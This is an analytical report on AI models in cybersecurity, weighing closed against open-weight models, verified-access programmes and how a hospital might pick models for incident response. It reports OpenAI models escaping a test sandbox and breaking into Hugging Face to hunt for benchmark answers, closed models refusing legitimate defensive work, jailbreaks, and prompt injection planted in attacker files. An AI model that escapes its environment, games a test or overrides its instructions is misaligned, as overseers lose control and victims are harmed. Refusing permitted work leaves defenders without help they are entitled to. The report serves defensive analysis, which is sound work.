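Published cases mostly involve closed models, especially Claude, which features in all of Anthropic's reports on misuse. This would probably be true even if most offenders preferred open-weight models, because Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but no company can see how people use a private copy of GLM-5.3. The cases show that some offenders use closed models, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

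In some of those cases, users did choose a model by the strength of its safeguards. The avian influenza researcher and Zhipu's staff, for example, turned to less protected models. The surveillance platform in Mali involved both kinds of release, since it was built with Claude and run with a local model.

There is also some evidence that criminals are interested in open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers' forum discussions of GLM-5.2, nine days after Z.ai released it. Some users had found that very basic jailbreaks were enough. Axios also notes that criminals already pay for purpose-built malicious models, jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys, and that they don't need these if they have a free model that can run without a provider watching. The forum posts don't show that any attacks succeeded, and people may exaggerate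 what they have done.

An offender might still have reasons to prefer a closed model. Closed models need no setup, the best ones are more capable than open-weight models, and a stolen key makes them free to use. As long as bans are slow and accounts are cheap, a criminal who already knows how to use Claude or ChatGPT may see no reason to switch.

### Whether strong safeguards buy time

The usual argument for spending heavily on protecting a closed model is that even a few months' delay before attackers can switch to an open-weight one is valuable. AISI describes the capability gap as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards.

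Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a test of this idea. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to 13 large US firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, but not to the public. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper that compares these firms with 267 Chinese technology firms without access. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. They disclosed about 40% more than 26 large firms from outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer because those firms are more alike. But Anthropic chose the participants, and they may have been about to find more flaws anyway. The paper also counts disclosed flaws, which remain dangerous until users install the fix.

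The counterargument is that open-weight models soon erase defenders' advantage. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, defenders had less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced before anyone could download a similar model.

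Whether five months is enough depends on who is defending. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that defences that stop one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against an intrusion. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated, because a hospital can't change its defences in a week the way a ransomware gang can change its tactics. The Chrome test supports Papadatos. Once a flaw is public, a cheap model can turn it into an attack within a day, so a hospital that takes months to install updates gains little from a large company finding the flaw early.

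Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned whether the delay mattered. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He considers GLM-5.3 to be at Mythos's level, and saw little public evidence of change more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. In his view, an open Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

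A run of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October" then strained the people who respond to cyberattacks. Lambert largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. One of Lambert's examples suggests why disaster doesn't follow at once. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit.

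Lambert's evidence counts against the prediction that an open model of this strength would cause immediate collapse. It is weaker evidence that an April release would have been harmless. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, some of the largest software companies had spent more than four months fixing flaws with Mythos Preview's help. If that work helped keep the release fairly quiet, the delay worked as its supporters hoped. Serious attacks may also take longer than two months to become public, especially when nobody can observe private use of the model.

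Open-weight models eventually erase defenders' advantage for any particular ability, but closed models keep gaining new abilities. If open-weight models stay about six months behind, so will the attackers who rely on them, and defenders will get a new head start with each advance. Defenders would lose that head start if open-weight models caught up, or if someone stole the weights of a leading closed model.

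The head start is shorter against skilled attackers, since AISI's experts got single answers from Claude Fable 5 within hours. The head start also depends on every developer with a comparable model. If one company releases a new ability with strong safeguards and a competitor releases the same ability a month later with weak ones, defenders get one month to prepare, even if the first open-weight version is still half a year away.

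## Choosing a model for defensive work

A head start is of little use to defenders if their model refuses to help. Security staff often have to show a model malicious code, stolen passwords or an intruder's commands, and a classifier can mistake this for an attack. An attacker who gets a refusal can lie about the purpose, open another account or download a model with its refusals removed. A defender who follows the rules has to stop or accept a weaker model's answer. Hugging Face, which ran into this in July 2026 while investigating a break-in, calls it "the asymmetry problem" in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

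### How far the asymmetry holds

Refusals also hinder attackers, who may have to spend thousands of dollars searching for a jailbreak and replace hundreds of banned accounts to misuse one of the best-protected closed models. Defenders can also prove who they are. A hospital can show that it owns the network it wants to protect, whereas a ransomware gang would need a stolen or borrowed identity. After verifying the hospital, a provider can relax the classifiers for that account and keep them strict for everyone else.

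That advantage disappears when an open-weight model is good enough for the attack. Closed models' refusals then hinder only defenders who depend on those models. But defenders can download the same open-weight model without breaking any rule, so they mainly lose the time it takes to switch. For example, a team might need an hour to switch to a model it has already installed and tested, but four days if it first has to find hardware and set everything up. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, so the unprepared team would have gotten its first answers as the attack ended.

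The asymmetry is therefore worst for a team that has neither verified access nor a model of its own when an attack begins.

### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. The intruder was an AI agent that acted without human direction. It got in through the system that processes datasets, collected credentials, and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

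Hugging Face then had to work out what the agent had done. The log contained more than 17,000 actions, most of which had failed or led to nothing. The company first tried to analyze it with leading closed models, which it used through commercial services. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked those requests. The company didn't name the models at first, but it later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused a large part of the work.

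Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. It used the model to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, collect traces that could reveal the intruder elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company named Z.ai's own release as the model it used, so a team may not need a copy with the refusals removed.

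OpenAI supports part of this account. It says Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies' teams first spoke.

They spoke because the intruder was a combination of OpenAI's own models. During a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, the models had escaped from a restricted environment and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's data. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct honest investigators during an emergency. It doesn't show what an outsider would have paid to jailbreak a public service, because no outsider had to.

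Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it has its own servers and engineers who know open-weight models well. Its business also depends on these models, so it has an interest in presenting them favorably. Still, its disclosure is fairly restrained. The company says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. At the time, Anthropic was offering vetted security teams reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, so a company that had enrolled might have met fewer refusals.

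### How often safeguards block legitimate work

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should therefore reach harmless material first. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

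Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, a security vendor's review, repeats Anthropic's figure that Fable 5 falls back to a weaker Opus model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate for security teams could be much higher than this average over all users. If 3% of sessions were security work and every one of them fell back, the overall rate could still be below 5%. The review also describes a test by Jamieson O'Reilly in which Fable 5's system sent all 181 steps of offensive work to Opus 4.8. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, also do such work.

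Purely defensive requests can also fail. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking two coding agents, one using Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for flaws in OpenWorker, an open-source program that Ng's team wrote. OpenAI's agent mapped out possible attacks competently but then refused to continue, and Anthropic's safeguards also flagged the review. The team finished it with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. This is a single case, and Ng campaigns for open-weight models, but reviewing one's own code is among the most clearly defensive kinds of security work.

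Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, and the cyber safeguards should interrupt users of Anthropic's coding agent about 60% less often per session than with Fable 5. The system still redirects penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, so a team that has to examine a supplier's software without its source code may still get the weaker model.

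The blocks were even broader in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was delaying the whole release by weeks or months. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A clinic that had 40 of these fallbacks a week would now have about six, if its questions were typical.

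The update mainly helped people asking about health or studying biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less. Anthropic uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why these requests are hard to sort. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the remaining blocks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a science benchmark, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for the newest Mythos and 74.6% for the newest Fable, a difference small enough to be chance. These scores are again averages, and a team that works on malware all day should expect to lose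 far more than five points.

### What trusted access unlocks

Anthropic reorganised its access for defenders in October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 as well as the newest Opus and Sonnet models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out the conditions:

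| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Teams protecting their own systems, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Internal and government red teams, and security testing firms | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Up to a few weeks, with Defense Access in the meantime |
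| Specialized Access | A limited group of organisations authorised to test high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | The fewest blocks | Case by case, together with the US government |

Nobody needs verification for reviewing code, patching known problems, looking for flaws in source code they own, or sorting security alerts.

Anthropic tested the effect of the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with a benchmark of ten multi-stage attacks, each tried five times. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

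That last result is 68%, almost the same as the 67.6% that Anthropic lists for the same model without safeguards, so Red Team Access seems to remove nearly all of the burden. Defense Access may still be useful despite its 46 blocked trials, because the benchmark tests attacking, which that tier isn't meant to allow. A team can find out how often Defense Access interrupts malware analysis by trying it on malware from past incidents.

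Verified users accept monitoring for misuse in return. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to them by default, though some customers who already have zero data retention are temporarily exempt. Even Red Team members face real-time blocks on anything that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

Some legitimate defenders still can't get access. Individual researchers can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only US organisations could use it, and the company was working with the government to admit others. A team that applies during an attack may wait days for an answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small security firm waiting for approval may have to compete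 for customers with a rival that already has it.

Anthropic has a separate program for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the other safeguards in place. It began with a few participants, and researchers can now apply.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes compared

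Anthropic has merged Project Glasswing, through which it first shared Mythos in April 2026, into the new Specialized Access programme. Existing members move to that programme, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Before the merger, the project had grown by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Newer versions have replaced Mythos 5. The current one, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than the $10 and $50 for the public Fable 5.1, so approved defenders don't pay extra for looser safeguards.

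OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, part of a project called Daybreak, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Liu, who had enrolled in OpenAI's programme and was applying to Anthropic's when writing *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, calls the two similar. In both, the company checks who the user is and then blocks less of their security work.

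Defenders can't tell from benchmark scores which programme offers the better model. Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on its benchmark of staged attacks and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that each company's models faced different tasks. Defenders can learn more by testing both models on the same past incident. Applying to both programmes is also useful, because one provider may refuse a task that the other allows, or may suddenly have to withdraw its models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks in June.

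### A procedure for choosing

1. **Sort the task.** The team asks whether the request looks like an attack and whether the data may leave the organisation. Drafting a password policy raises neither problem. Analysing malware looks like an attack, and patient records may have to stay in the building.
2. **Try ordinary access first.** For work that providers allow everyone to do, a public closed model is usually the most capable choice and needs no setup.
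3. **Apply for verified access early.** A team that expects to analyse malware or test its own defences should apply before it needs to, and check that its usual tasks get through.
4. **Keep a tested open-weight model.** This is for emergencies in which a closed model refuses, and for data that can't go to an outside company.

If a closed model refuses a request during an incident, the team should switch models rather than keep rewording the request. Repeated rewording could look like a jailbreak attempt, and the team could lose its account. In an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Clem Delangue of Hugging Face named flagged accounts as one danger of depending on closed models in an emergency.

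"Tested" should mean that the team has tried the model on a case with known answers. For example, the team could take the log of an old incident in which its staff identified 20 malicious actions and count how many of them each model finds. If the closed model finds 19 and the private model finds 17, the private model is probably good enough for an emergency. If the private model finds only six, the team needs a better model or more outside help.

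### What a private model costs its user

The private model will usually be weaker, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months on cyber tasks. The gap may not matter for reading logs, where GLM-5.2 did well enough for Hugging Face, but it matters more for finding subtle flaws in complicated software.

Hardware is another cost. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 372 gigabytes, which fits on four Nvidia H200 chips. At the earlier rental price of about $17 an hour for all four, reserving the chips for a year would cost roughly $150,000. Renting them only for a four-hour drill every month and for 48 hours during one real incident would cost about $1,600. With the cheaper plan, however, the chips may not be available when they are needed, and the data still goes to a cloud company, though not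 to an AI developer.

Smaller organisations may manage with a smaller model or modest hardware. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for this kind of analysis. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself can run on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small Spark computers. Neither comment is evidence of how well such a setup works, but a team can cheaply test one on an old log.

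A downloaded model can also be a security risk itself. Rohit Valia, who runs the company Tumeryk, told SC Media that organisations should test open models for changes in behaviour as well as for flaws in their code. The advice is sensible, though Valia was also recommending trust scores for models. A team can download the model from its developer's official page and compare the file's checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the published one. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since publication. It can't rule out hidden behaviour in the developer's version, so the model should run without internet access or permission to change anything.

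Allowing the model only to read and report also protects against the attacker. An attacker's files may contain text written to mislead any AI model that reads them, such as an instruction to ignore a certain address. Under this restriction, the worst result is a wrong report, which a person can check.

An employee could also use a private model to write attack tools, and no provider would notice. The organisation itself has to guard against this misuse by limiting the model to named staff, logging every prompt and answer, and having someone other than the users review the log. It should also protect its verified accounts on closed services, because a stolen verified account would help a criminal more than an ordinary one.

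### A hospital facing an intrusion

Suppose a hospital's security system raises an alarm at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Someone has logged in as an administrator from abroad and is copying files. The hospital has three security staff. They applied for Defense Access in the spring, and they have GLM-5.2 ready to run on servers they can rent at short notice, under a contract that covers patient data.

The first steps don't need a model. The staff block the administrator's account, disconnect the affected servers and call the people who run the clinical systems. Then they divide the analysis:

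| Task | What the team uses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the night's alerts, with patient details removed | An ordinary closed model | Needs no verification |
| Analysing a program the intruder left behind | A closed model under Defense Access | The tier covers malware analysis |
| Reading logs that contain patients' names | The private model | The records stay under the hospital's control |
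| Anything the closed models refuse | The private model | There is no time to appeal |
| Checking whether the intruder could reach the infusion pumps | Staff and the pumps' manufacturer | A mistake could injure a patient |

The price of the models hardly affects these choices. If the log has 17,000 entries of 500 tokens each and the model reads it five times, the input comes to 42.5 million tokens. With a million tokens of output, Mythos 5.2 would cost about $380, while renting four chips for a day would cost about $410. The hospital would lose far more if its staff spent that day filling in an application or installing software.

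By morning the private model has produced a timeline and a list of 12 accounts the intruder may have used. The staff check each account against the original log before acting, because closing the wrong one could lock a doctor out of patient records. They also replace the names with codes and ask a second model to look for accounts the first one missed. On Monday they change the stolen passwords, report the breach as the law requires, and delete the copies of patient data from the rented servers.

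A hospital that had not prepared would have fewer options. It could still use ordinary access for alerts and drafting notices, or hire a security firm that already has verified access. It may also benefit from closed models indirectly, through security tools that include them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into existing security tools and mentions teams that defend hospitals. For a hospital with three security staff, buying such a tool may be more realistic than running a large model.

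### The dispute over open weights

The Hugging Face case came up in a wider debate over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, the companies conceded that these models carry real and distinct risks, but argued that they strengthen defence by letting more people find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

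The events of that summer support this argument well. Hugging Face and Ng's team both finished defensive work with open-weight models after closed ones refused. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the company Winfunc used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in NGINX, a program that runs many of the world's websites. No provider can withdraw a downloaded model in the middle of an investigation. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, also argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies for access, pricing and the ability to inspect what they use.

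Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His doubt is reasonable, because a better safeguard can't reach the copies people already have, and Anthropic found the biological misuse it disclosed in September only because the work passed through its servers. Trusted access could also give a hospital a powerful model without giving the same model to the gang attacking it.

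Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones run on. The letter opposes a ban, while Amodei's quoted objection concerns safeguards. A person could accept that objection and still oppose a ban, for instance because a ban in one country would not remove the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

David Sacks drew a stronger conclusion from the Hugging Face case, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His argument is persuasive for reading attack logs, which an open-weight model could already do. It doesn't justify removing limits on abilities that only the strongest closed models have. A month earlier, Sacks had defended the withdrawal of Fable 5 over a jailbreak that might have exposed such abilities.

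It is harder to decide whether to release the weights of a model much more capable than those already available. Attackers and defenders would get the model at the same time, but attackers can use a new flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to repair it before they benefit.

### When repair is slower than discovery

Glasswing partners, who have access to Mythos, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. At least 33,000 of the flaws found by the partners and Anthropic are critical or high in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied data. These figures count flaws found rather than fixed, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them.

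Pesoli and colleagues offer a way to see why cheaper discovery may achieve little by itself. They divide the cost of an accepted repair into stages:

cost per accepted repair = (finding + checking + preparing the repair + reviewing and releasing it) / number of genuine flaws

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $2,000, and 200 of them are genuine. Checking each report takes an hour, preparing each repair takes four hours, and reviewing and releasing it takes two. At $100 an hour for labor, the total is $222,000, or $1,110 per repair. If the model were free, the cost per repair would fall only to $1,100. If instead better evidence in each report cut the checking time to half an hour, it would fall to $860.

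A model that helps people check and repair flaws can therefore be more useful than one that only finds them faster. CyberScoop reports that people used Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code and suggesting fixes, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Firefox 150 alone included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos had identified. Mozilla had connected the model to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing updates.

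Many open-source projects have no such systems, and a few volunteers may have to read every report. Many poor reports can leave them less time for the serious ones. CyberScoop also cites a joint report in which three security organisations predict that attackers will overwhelm organisations in the near term by using AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Anthropic has begun giving grants for repairing open-source software, according to SecurityWeek. Funding maintainers may now do more good than another round of scanning.

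Finding a flaw can help a team that can't fix it yet, because the team can disconnect the affected machine or watch it more closely. An attacker with a similar model might have found the flaw anyway. But once a fix is public, anyone who is slow to install it becomes an easier target.

Hospitals often have good reasons to be slow to install updates, since they can't restart an intensive care unit's computers whenever an update arrives. They also depend on suppliers to repair most of their software. If suppliers release 50 updates a month and a hospital can safely install 20, its backlog grows by 30 a month, and a model that finds more flaws in the suppliers' products won't reduce it. If five of the updates protect machines that outsiders can reach, a model that correctly identifies those five would let the staff install them first.

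Attackers would still have other ways in if defenders patched every software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers began 20% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, 22% by abusing credentials and 16% by phishing. The intruder in the hospital example logged in with an administrator's password, so a month spent looking for software flaws might not have kept them out.
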